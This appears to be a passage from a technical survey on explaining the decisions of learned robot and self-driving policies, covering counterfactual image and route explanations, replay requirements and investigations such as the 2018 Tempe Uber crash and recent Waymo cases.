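| Prediction of the new map | 94.5% | 77.1% |
| Both | 100% | 57.9% |

The penalty made the edits smaller but did little to help them produce the desired action. Most of the improvement in success rate came from predicting the new map. The final version still altered more than half of the pixels at least slightly, so an engineer has to pick out the changes that matter. Results were worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the method produced the desired action in only 39 to 43% of cases.

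On the same highway task, Olson and colleagues' method produced the desired action 99.8% of the time but changed 99.3% of the pixels. In Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, Samadi and colleagues found that the method often succeeded by generating the same scene repeatedly. A method can therefore achieve a high success rate by reusing an image that has little to do with the situation the engineer asked about.

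### Editing objects in street scenes

*STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, explains a classifier that judges from photographs of real streets whether a car may move forward. This classifier is simpler than a policy that drives. The method first labels every pixel with a category, such as road, car or traffic light. It then gives each category a latent code for its appearance and searches for new codes that change the decision, while keeping the labelled layout fixed.

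The user can restrict the search to chosen categories and ask, for example, how the traffic lights would have to change, which a saliency map cannot show. But the search cannot move, add or remove cars because the layout is fixed, and it cannot repaint just one car because all cars share a single code.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, remove these restrictions. Their generator describes a scene as 40 "blobs", each with five numbers for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a list of numbers for its appearance. The distance from the original adds up the changes over all the blobs:

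Σₖ ‖φₖ − φₖ°‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ°‖₁

where φₖ holds the spatial numbers of blob k, ψₖ its appearance, and the small circle marks the original values. The generator does not draw a blob whose size is zero or negative, so the search can also add and remove objects.

In one example, the classifier judged that the car could go left. The search reversed this judgment by moving the cars parked on the left closer. When the researchers restricted the search to a yellow car, it moved that car to the left, and when they restricted it to the road, it added a double line. All three changes are valid counterfactual explanations, and restricting the search lets an engineer test one possible cause at a time.

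Zemni and colleagues tested *OCTET* and *STEEX* on four driving decisions at several settings. The generated images changed the classifier's decision in 44 to 100% of cases, and in more than 90% of cases in most settings. These methods adjust each image until the classifier's decision changes, whereas Huber and colleagues' generator produces its image in a single pass. This probably explains much of the difference in success rates.

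### Errors that come from the generator or the map

A generated counterfactual mixes changes that the policy responds to with the generator's errors. Olson and colleagues show a generated Seaquest frame with two submarines, although the training data never contained more than one. Saulières reproduces an image made with the same method in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing, so the image cannot explain why she would move left. In Samadi and colleagues' driving tests, the generator from *GANterfactual-RL* moved cars off the road and faded out others that were irrelevant to the decision.

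People can spot visual mistakes in a generated image, but a realistic image can mislead them too. A generator trained on scenes grouped by the policy's action learns which features usually accompany each action, including features that don't cause it. When Samadi and colleagues asked what would make one policy slow down, their generator surrounded the car with vehicles in all lanes. They took this and similar edits as a sign that the policy was rational. But if the policy usually slows down in heavy traffic, the generator would learn to add heavy traffic, even if the policy responds only to the car in front. Removing the added vehicles one at a time would show which ones affected the policy's decision.

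Errors can also enter before the search begins. *OCTET* first has to redraw the photograph from blobs, and a road sign lost at this step would be missing from both the redrawn image and the changed one. Zemni and colleagues therefore require the classifier to produce the same output for the redrawn image as for the photograph, and they compare its internal features for the two. An engineer should repeat this check for every explanation.

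A faulty saliency map can also bias the counterfactual in a way that hides the map's error. Suppose a robot slows down for a pedestrian but the map highlights only a nearby sign. The generator is then penalized more for changing the pedestrian than for changing the sign, so it searches for a change to the sign that alters the action. If it finds one, the counterfactual seems to confirm the map, even though the penalty made a contrary result unlikely. SAFE-RL makes its maps with Eigen-CAM, which uses the main pattern of activity in the network's image layers and ignores the action being explained. The starting map is therefore the same whether the engineer asks about turning left or slowing down.

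Even a correct gradient map can mislead a counterfactual search. The slowed three-beam robot has readings of 0.9, 0.95 and 2 metres, and its gradient map is (1, 0, 0). It can reach 0.6 metres per second only if the first reading increases by 0.2 metres and the second by 0.15, but a search guided by this map would avoid changing the second. Changing the first reading alone cannot raise the speed above 0.45 metres per second. When a guided search fails, the engineer should run it again without the map before concluding that no small change would have worked.

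### Keeping the changed scene possible

The usual way to guard against adversarial changes is to restrict the search to what a generator can produce. *CF-OPT* (2024), which explains decisions made by planning software, found that a naive search over the raw inputs produced adversarial examples. It searches a generator's latent code instead, and adds a penalty that keeps the code close to those of ordinary data. Without this penalty, the search can reach codes that the generator was not trained on.

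Using a generator or a set of shapes does not guarantee that a robust feature of the scene changed the action. An engineer can test this by adding realistic sensor noise to the counterfactual scan many times and counting how often the policy still outputs the new action. If it reverts to the original action when the readings change by a centimetre or two, the search has probably exploited a quirk of the network.

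Ties between actions need a similar check. In one of Samadi and colleagues' examples, the policy rated "faster" and "idle" equally because the car was already at top speed. Their counterfactual for "idle" blocked the right-hand lane, but because the two actions were tied, almost any change could have switched the policy's choice.

Counterfactual inputs that look realistic can still break physical rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated bike-sharing network, which has rules such as that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has docks. With a version of *GANterfactual-RL* adapted to numerical data, 82% of the counterfactuals obeyed the rules. With three variants of *RACCER* (2023), which accepts only situations the system can reach by acting, all of them did.

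The safer methods took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while the generator took less than a millisecond after more than half a day of training. An investigator can usually wait three minutes, so the safer methods look like the better choice for explaining a failure.

Recomputing the whole lidar scan in a simulator avoids impossible readings, but removing an obstacle is harder than adding one because the log has no data on what was behind it. If the box in front of the stopped three-beam robot is removed, the robot drives at 1 metre per second when the space behind the box is open, drives at 0.3 metres per second when there is a wall 0.8 metres away, and stays stopped when the wall is 0.45 metres away. The engineer therefore has to find out what was behind the box, or try several possibilities and report how the result depends on them.

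## Counterfactual questions about routes and action sequences

A changed scan can explain one action, but people often want to know about a whole route. Suppose a delivery robot drives round a building instead of through it. The choice may have depended on something far ahead, such as a staircase at the other end, which no sensor could detect from the entrance.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a passenger is unlikely to ask why a car changed its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it took one route instead of another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes an older observation that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". The simplest reply is to have the planner produce the other route and compare the totals, but an answer such as "35 seconds instead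 of 30" does not show where the extra five seconds come from.

A fuller answer to why a robot took one route rather than another can describe a different map, or a different belief about places the robot has not seen, that would have led it to take the other route. It can also describe a different sequence of actions that would have turned out better, although this does not show why the robot acted as it did. Sometimes the robot's goal explains its route. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a robot taxi that makes a detour to pick up someone else.

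### The smallest change to the map

Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, explain routes on navigation meshes, which divide the walkable surface into polygons. Each polygon has a terrain type, and each type has a cost per metre. In their main experiments, easy terrain costs 1 per metre, and hard terrain, such as stairs, costs 8. The planner picks the route with the lowest total

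cost = Σⱼ dⱼcⱼ

where dⱼ is the length of segment j and cⱼ is the cost per metre of its terrain.

The user draws the route they expected. The program then solves an inverse shortest-path problem, looking for the fewest polygons whose terrain type would have to change to make that route optimal.

Suppose route A is 30 metres of flat floor and route B is 10 metres of floor plus 4 metres of stairs, with each metre of stairs counted as 8 metres of floor. A has a weighted length of 30 and B has a weighted length of 10 + 4 × 8 = 42, so the robot takes A. The stairs consist of four polygons, each a metre long, and one of the floor polygons on route A is 3 metres long.

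| Change to the map | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 42 |
| One stair polygon becomes easy | 30 | 35 |
| Two stair polygons become easy | 30 | 28 |
| The 3-metre floor polygon on A becomes hard | 51 | 42 |

The smallest change that makes route B best is to relabel one floor polygon on route A. The resulting answer, "B would be best if part of A were difficult terrain", is correct but not much help to a user who wants to know why the robot avoided the stairs. That user would probably expect an answer that relabels any two of the four stair polygons.

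*Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) applies the method to a real road map of central London and produces similar answers. The program can change road closures, one-way rules, speed limits and congestion. Users can also ask why the route avoids a certain place. In one case, using the shortest route through that place gave an explanation with 11 changes, while searching over many routes gave an explanation with only 4. Part of the shorter explanation was that the Strand, a main road, was not closed to traffic.

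One way to avoid such answers is to allow only causes that are really present. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a map without traffic and adds back only as much of the current delay as is needed to make the recommended route the fastest. In its example from Seattle, the explanation is heavy traffic on one bridge.

The paper illustrates the principle with a direct road that always takes 100 units of time. The alternative is to take one of several parallel roads and then a shared road. Each of these roads takes 49 units without traffic and 51 with it, so the alternative takes 98 units when there is no traffic. A delay on the shared road alone raises this to 100, which makes the direct road a joint fastest route. Explaining the choice of the direct road by delays on the parallel roads would mean listing every one of them.

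Brandão and colleagues' program has to compare the user's route with a huge number of others. To save time, it starts by comparing it only with the robot's route. It finds the smallest map change that makes the user's route score at least as well on the planner's criteria, then runs the planner on the changed map. If a third route now scores best, the program adds it to the comparison and repeats the process. On a campus map with 4,935 nodes, this took 1.6 seconds for an explanation with 37 changed polygons.

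That question had 22 equally small answers, but some questions have none. For example, with terrain costs of 1 and 8 per metre, a 300-metre detour would cost at least 300, while route A would cost 240 if all of it were hard terrain. No change of terrain could therefore make the detour the lowest-cost route. In such cases, the program can answer the question for a similar route that could have the lowest cost.

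In a study with 19 people who had used or developed planning software, participants guessed which of two routes was faster and then saw an explanation. The median share of correct guesses was about 80% with one smallest change, and about 65% with either the difference in cost alone or every smallest change. Each method had only 12 or 13 participants, so the differences may be due to chance, but a list of up to 27 alternatives could plausibly confuse people.

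PEER, a European research project, chose the same kind of explanation for its 2025 competition on wheelchair routes in Amsterdam. For example, an explanation might be that a shorter route would be the best one if a stretch of pavement were slightly wider. *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (Vos and Lutz, 2026) describes the fastest entry, which took 9.0 seconds on average.

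All these methods explain a planner that adds up explicit costs. A neural policy that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no terrain costs to change. The methods are still useful for a robot whose planner chooses the route and whose neural network only follows it, since a strange detour would then come from the planner.

### The smallest change to a belief

A robot in an unfamiliar building has no complete map to change. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) combines a neural network with an explicit planner for this case. The simulated robot is given its goal's location but no route there, so it must choose which unexplored opening to try next.

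For each opening, the network receives a panoramic image and the relative positions of the goal and the opening. It outputs three estimates: the probability P that the opening leads to the goal, the expected cost R_S of reaching the goal if it does, and the expected cost R_E of exploring and turning back if it does not. The planner uses these to calculate the expected cost of trying opening a first:

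Q(a) = D(a) + P(a) · R_S(a) + (1 − P(a)) · [R_E(a) + min Q(a′)]

D(a) is the distance to opening a through space the robot has already seen. The minimum is over the remaining openings a′, starting from where the robot would then be. The robot heads for the opening with the lowest Q and recalculates as it sees more.

Suppose the robot can enter a room 2 metres away or a corridor 4 metres away, and their entrances are 6 metres apart. Either would take another 20 metres if it led to the goal. Discovering a dead end would cost 10 metres in the room and 34 in the corridor. To keep the example short, assume that if one is a dead end, the other certainly leads to the goal. Then

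Q(room) = 2 + 20P + (1 − P)(10 + 6 + 20) = 38 − 16P

Q(corridor) = 4 + 20P + (1 − P)(34 + 6 + 20) = 64 − 40P

If the network gives the room a probability of 90% and the corridor 80%, the expected travel distances are 23.6 and 32 metres, so the robot enters the room. It would have chosen the corridor if the room's estimate had been below 37.5%. It would also have chosen the corridor if the estimates had been 60% for the room and 90% for the corridor, which give 28.4 and 28 metres. Raising only the corridor's estimate, even to 100%, would not have changed the choice.

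Stein's program finds such a change by adjusting the network's weights in small steps until the opening the user asks about has the same expected cost as the one the robot chose. The explanation uses template sentences to list how the most important estimates, usually four, changed.

The planner chooses using the same estimates that appear in this explanation, so an engineer can put changed estimates into the formula and see whether the choice changes. A saliency map of an end-to-end policy can't be checked this directly. But all the estimates share the same weights, so unlisted estimates change too. An engineer should therefore enter only the listed changes and confirm that they are enough to change the choice.

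The explanation also doesn't cover how the network arrives at its estimates. It might show that the robot entered a storeroom because the network gave the room a 90% chance of leading to the goal, but not what in the image produced that figure. Stein acknowledges this gap and warns that the network may learn artificially high probabilities because they improve the robot's routes. A user who took the 90% as an accurate forecast would then be misled. The planner also assumes that unexplored space contains no loops, which is false in many buildings.

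### What the 9.1% and 12.7% measure

Stein trained the network with nearly the same procedure that produces the explanations. At each recorded decision, a program with access to the whole map identified the best opening, and a training step shifted the most important estimates in favour of that opening. If these shifts contained no useful information, the trained robot should navigate badly.

The table shows the average distance over 1,000 simulated journeys through university floor plans that were not used in training.

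| Planner | Average distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, treats unseen space as empty | 46.70 | – |
| Network trained without the explanation steps | 44.34 | 5.1% |
| Explanation steps change all estimates | 43.52 | 6.8% |
| Explanation steps change four estimates | 42.46 | 9.1% |

The 9.1% reduction is therefore relative to a planner that does no learning. Relative to the network trained without explanation steps, the reduction is 4.2%. In a simpler maze the gap between the two networks was much larger, with reductions of 23.2% with explanation steps and 1.3% without. But Stein had weakened the ordinary training signal in the maze by a factor of 40, because at full strength it produced good results there on its own.

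The 12.7% includes corrections during the journeys. Stein selected the 50 journeys on which the 9.1% planner did worst relative to the planner without learning. In each, the program generated one explanation at the start of the longest stretch of bad decisions, and the robot kept the changed weights for the rest of the journey. The average distance fell from 124.24 to 93.77, but the planner without learning averaged 85.05.

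Across all 1,000 journeys, this saves another 3.6% of the learned planner's distance. The 12.7% figure appears to come from adding 9.1% and 3.6%, which are percentages of different totals. The averages give a combined reduction of about 12.3%.

The corrections depended on knowing the whole map and which journeys had gone badly, so a robot could not have made them by itself. But they show that a single explanation can contain enough information to repair a decision. When changes were limited to four estimates, 37 of the 50 corrections succeeded. The experiments had no human participants, so they do not show whether an engineer reading the explanation would have known what to repair.

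### A better sequence of actions

After a failure, an engineer may also want to know what the robot should have done. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that starts from the same situation, earns more total reward and differs as little as possible from the recorded sequence. They measure the difference as

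D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the recorded action at step t, a′ₜ is the changed one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The program trains a new policy in a simulator rather than searching for each sequence directly. At the end of each run, it subtracts a penalty proportional to D from the original reward. The engineer can also require particular actions in certain states, such as an emergency stop whenever a person is too close.

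Dividing by the size of the recorded action strongly biases the search against braking at moments when the robot did not brake. If δ is 0.01, raising the brake command from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.2 to D, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 10. Yet braking at such a moment may be the change that would have prevented a collision.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on insulin dosing and on Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, and left driving to future work. In the single-environment version of Lunar Lander, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test recordings, while rerunning the original policy found one for 61%. A higher reward in a new run is therefore weak evidence that the changed actions fixed a mistake.

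Even a clearly better action sequence would not explain why the policy chose the original one. It might show that braking half a second earlier would have avoided a chair, but not whether the policy failed to respond to the chair or responded too late. The search also uses the reward function to judge which sequences are better, so if the reward ignores how close the robot comes to people, the search will not correct a near miss.

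### Routes that look better in hindsight

*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) studies a simulated search robot that has to find a missing person on a grid. The robot can detect the person only from nearby. It earns 500 points for finding them and 3 for visiting a place of interest. After the search, the user can see where the person was and draw a route that looks better.

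In one run, the user's route would have scored 334, while the robot's scored 270. But the person's location was unknown to the robot when it set out, so the program compares the two plans over every possible location. The table shows how often each plan achieves each objective, with later successes counting slightly less.

| Objective | Robot's plan | User's route |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the person | 0.731 | 0.296 |
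| Visiting the place of interest | 0.036 | 0.684 |

Multiplying by the points gives about 366 for the robot's plan and 150 for the user's route. The robot's plan was much better given the information the robot had, and the user's route won only because the person happened to be on it. It is also easy to judge a plan by its outcome after an accident, when everyone knows which corridor had the open hatch.

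However, the comparison is a little unfair to the user. The robot's plan changes when a sensor picks up a sign of the person, while the program treats the user's drawing as a fixed list of moves. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that a real searcher would also react to new information.

### Situations the robot could have reached

A counterfactual can also fail by describing a situation the robot could never have reached. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that in reinforcement learning, two states can have almost identical features and still be many actions apart. They show a chess position that closely resembles the original but can't be reached from it by any sequence of legal moves.

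Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may be 20 centimetres apart on the map but 40 metres apart by the shortest drive. The counterfactual "The robot would have reached the goal if it had been 20 centimetres further left" then describes a different route, even though the change in position is small. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore want the distance between two states to include how long it takes to get from one to the other. They also want it to reflect chance, since a counterfactual is poor advice if the robot can reach the suggested state only by luck.

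They mainly aim to advise on what to do next, so they require the new state to be reachable from the original one. This requirement is too strict for an accident investigation, because the robot cannot undo the collision and never controlled a pedestrian's position. A more suitable requirement is that the alternative could have developed from an earlier moment in the same run, through different actions by the robot or different events around it.

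### How the answer depends on the simulator

An engineer has to simulate a different action to find out where it would have led, and the result depends on how other road users behave in the simulation. Suppose a car and the vehicle 12 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second, and the engineer asks what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. If the simulator replays the recorded traffic, the vehicle behind drives on and hits the car. If the simulated driver behind reacts after half a second and brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres and there is no collision, but with a reaction time of one second the gap would have to shrink by 15 metres, so the vehicles collide.

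Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether other traffic reacts to four neural driving systems. They ran 656 simulated episodes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their path. Collisions that were not the tested system's fault fell from 195, nearly all of them rear-end, to 9. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

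Replacing the reactive traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles changed whether a collision occurred in 52% of episodes for one system and 45% for another. Repeating the same simulation changed this in only 5 to 6%. The simple version also had fewer vehicles, so the difference is not due to reactions alone. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their traffic behaves like real drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses neural networks trained to imitate road users and reports that they are more realistic than rule-based vehicles. An explanation based on such traffic also depends on how well the networks predict what a driver would have done.

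Some developers use world models, networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record after a given action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that these models can leave out the event being investigated. Suppose a car pulled out of a side street and an engineer asks what would have happened if the robot had accelerated. The model usually receives only the new action and the video from before the car appeared, so the plausible future it generates may not include the car.

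A true counterfactual also has to use the rest of the recording. The engineer infers from it what was going on in the scene, changes the robot's action, and then predicts the result. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this on 186 cases in a driving simulator, where they could get the right answer by rerunning the same scene with the new action. On a scale where 0 means the event is missing and 1 means it matches the rerun, two world models scored 0.38 and 0.31 when used in the normal way. Copying evidence from the rest of the recording into the new camera view raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

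The test covers only one second after the change and assumes that nobody else reacts to it. That assumption is reasonable because human drivers need about a second to respond. For a question about a different route, the assumption does not hold, because other road users have several minutes to react.

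## The evidence available after an incident

Computing a saliency map or a counterfactual requires a working copy of the policy and the exact input it received. After an incident, an investigator has to recover both, and the robot may not have recorded enough for that.

The investigator needs to establish what the system sensed, what it computed, what it did, and which change would have prevented the harm. The robot's actions are often the easiest to reconstruct, because other devices and bystanders' cameras record them too. Its computations leave no trace outside the robot, so if the developers did not log them, the investigator has to recover them by replay, running the recorded sensor data through the same version of the policy.

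### What a replay needs

An investigator can trust a replay only if it reproduces what the robot did, so the log must contain the policy's commands as well as its sensor data. The sensor data must also be what the policy received. Video recorders usually compress images, so the stored frames can differ from the ones the network processed. Suppose a lidar robot's network takes only the shortest reading in each sector. If the robot had logged only those readings, an engineer could rerun the network but could not recompute the scan with a box moved. If it had logged only the full scan, the engineer would also need the code that reduced it.

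Without the weights, the engineer cannot run the policy or compute its gradients. A later version is a poor substitute, since the developer may have changed it in response to the incident. The engineer also needs the surrounding software, the sensor calibration and any map the robot used.

Many policies carry internal memory between time steps. Suppose the three-beam robot slows down smoothly by averaging the speed from its rule with its previous speed. It is driving at 1 metre per second when the readings become 0.9, 0.95 and 2 metres. The rule gives 0.4, so the robot drives at 0.7. An engineer who replays only that scan, with the previous speed set to zero, gets 0.2. Replaying the preceding scans as well fixes this here, because the error halves with each scan and is below 0.01 metres per second after seven. For a language-guided robot that uses camera views from its whole route, the engineer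 may need a recording of the whole route.

Losing timing information causes errors that are harder to notice. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour covers about 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If a replay pairs a camera image with a lidar scan that is a tenth of a second too old, the same pedestrian appears at two distances about 2 metres apart. In a system like *Robostral Navigate*, which plans paths more often than it sets waypoints, the engineer also has to know which waypoint the path network was using.

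If a policy generates its actions from random noise, the log must also include the seed, the starting number from which the program produced that noise. Without the seed, the engineer can only sample what the robot might have done. If the policy drives into a box on 2% of samples, there is a 13% chance that 100 replays will show no collision. Even with the seed, a different processor can round numbers slightly differently, which may change the action when two options are almost tied.

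### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected and classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion in separate steps, rather than with an end-to-end policy. The car logged results from each step.

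The investigators built a timeline from a playback of the sensor data that Uber gave them. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, also identifies the exact software version. The table gives the timeline's main entries.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
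| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
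| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

According to the log, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the system reported no sensor failures, so the sensors did not miss her. The software then failed to predict that she was crossing.

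This happened because the software was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. At 2.6 seconds it had just reclassified her as a bicycle, so it had no position history and treated her as stationary. A tenth of a second later it had some history, but it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The log shows the wrong predictions, and the investigators could explain them because people had written the rules that produced them.

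The last entries show why the car did not brake hard. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than it allowed. It then suppressed braking for a second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

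The software's more important failure came before the one-second suppression, in the 4.4 seconds after the first detection, when it could have slowed the car gently if it had predicted her path correctly. By the time the suppression began, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software let braking increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once, within those limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 32 and 35.

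The NTSB also reports simulations of what would have happened with different equipment. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the braking system's performance somewhat.

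Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The new version kept an object's history after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing anywhere, but it also included other changes, so the simulation does not show which change was needed. Both companies tested a different system in the same scene, so neither result is a counterfactual explanation of the software that was driving the car when it crashed.

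The investigators relied on Uber for the record of what its software had computed. They could check Uber's data on the car's motion against data from Volvo's control modules, and the two sources agreed, but Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian.

Video alone would have been misleading. In recordings from a dash camera and the driving system's forward camera, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the dash-camera video. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

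The car had a human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and a camera facing her showed that she looked down for most of the last 6 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors. Even a perfect explanation of the software would not have included these failures by the operator and the company.

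### What an end-to-end policy would have left

If an end-to-end policy had driven the same car into the same collision, the log might contain camera images, radar and lidar data, and the planned speed and path at each moment. It would not contain classifications or predicted paths for the pedestrian, because the policy would not have produced any.

Before the operator touched the wheel, the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 miles per hour for a planned right turn at the next junction. Investigators knew this because Uber's system had logged the deceleration plan, which it generated 3.6 seconds before impact. From the surviving speed data alone, it would be easy to mistake the slowing for a late, weak reaction to the pedestrian.

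If everything needed for a replay had survived, an engineer could compute a saliency map of the speed command at, say, 2.6 seconds. A highlighted pedestrian would be evidence that the command depended on her. But the map would look much the same whether the policy was treating her as a stationary object beside the lane or as a vehicle driving in the next lane. If the policy was holding its speed at an upper limit, a gradient map might be blank. The engineer would need to experiment on the recovered policy to distinguish these possibilities.

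Developers can train an end-to-end model to output objects and predicted paths alongside its driving plan. Those outputs would be worth logging, but the plan may not depend on them. Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning had the same weakness.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Recent US investigations concern Waymo, whose learned driving model also outputs explicit objects. In one case, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video from a school security camera and from the car to establish, in its preliminary findings, that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked. The findings do not yet include when the car's software first detected the child.

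The first official accounts of the scene differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. Its opening summary describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NTSB, she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed between that car and the SUV in front. An engineer building a counterfactual would need to establish where the vehicles were, because their positions determine when the child came into view.

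The other investigation concerns cars that pass stopped school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as a behaviour in which cars that had stopped for a bus would sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. By the time Waymo filed the report, all affected cars had received the new software, so anyone who wanted to replay the old behaviour would have needed an archived copy of the old software.

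On 12 January 2026, about a month after the recall, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car first stopped and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

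This exchange, like Uber's classifications, is a useful intermediate record. It suggests that the software had registered a possible school bus and that a person gave the wrong answer. It does not prove that the answer made the car move, because four other vehicles had already passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and the software might have responded to them too. Replaying the scene with the answer changed to "Yes" would test whether the answer made the car move, provided that the log shows exactly when the answer arrived.

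NTSB's preliminary findings on the Austin and Santa Monica cases mention neither saliency maps nor counterfactual explanations. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists both cases as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report on those incidents to take 12 to 24 months. The Tempe report took 20 months. A company may replace its software many times in that period.

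NHTSA returned to the recall in November 2026, when it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the agency questions whether the software update worked. A repair also tests the explanation behind it. If cars with the update still pass stopped school buses, the original diagnosis may have been wrong or incomplete, although Austin shows that a different fault could produce the same behaviour.

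A description of behaviour can sometimes narrow down the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, Waymo cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through. This places the problem in how the cars choose a response after detection.

### Recording rules and proposals

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. For a learned policy, those states would have to include its memory. Someone would also have to archive the policy's weights, because the recorder might store only data that changes.

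In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze quote a more demanding recommendation from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, that automated decision-making systems should be "available, and able, to be interrogated post-incident", with key data stored from before, during and after an accident. Interrogating a policy requires a working copy of it, so the recommendation comes close to requiring replay. But Omeiza and Kunze point out that the consultation paper containing it did not explain the requirements in more detail. "Key data" could mean every camera frame or only the speed and braking.

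Existing UN rules require much less. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to store time-stamped records of events, such as when the system was switched on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records can show whether the driver or the system was in control, but they are not enough to rerun a decision.

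The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk AI systems, but this requirement does not apply directly to cars. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2025) that the requirement has to be written into further acts under EU vehicle law. They add that regulators still need to define which of a car's AI systems count as safety components.

Access to evidence after an incident matters as much as recording it. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a framework that the research company TRL wrote for the UK government, describes three kinds of investigation. The police would look for offences by people, a regulator would check whether the vehicle met its safety requirements, and an independent body would investigate without assigning blame so that others could learn from the incident. The framework covers near misses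 as well as collisions.

Arnold and Perren expect the manufacturer to do much of the causal analysis in the regulator's investigations. They also warn that the technology is commercially sensitive and that investigations will depend on obtaining and interpreting its data. This dependence is greater for learned policies. A table and a description of the rules were enough for outsiders to follow the reasoning in Tempe, but checking a manufacturer's saliency map requires the input and the weights.

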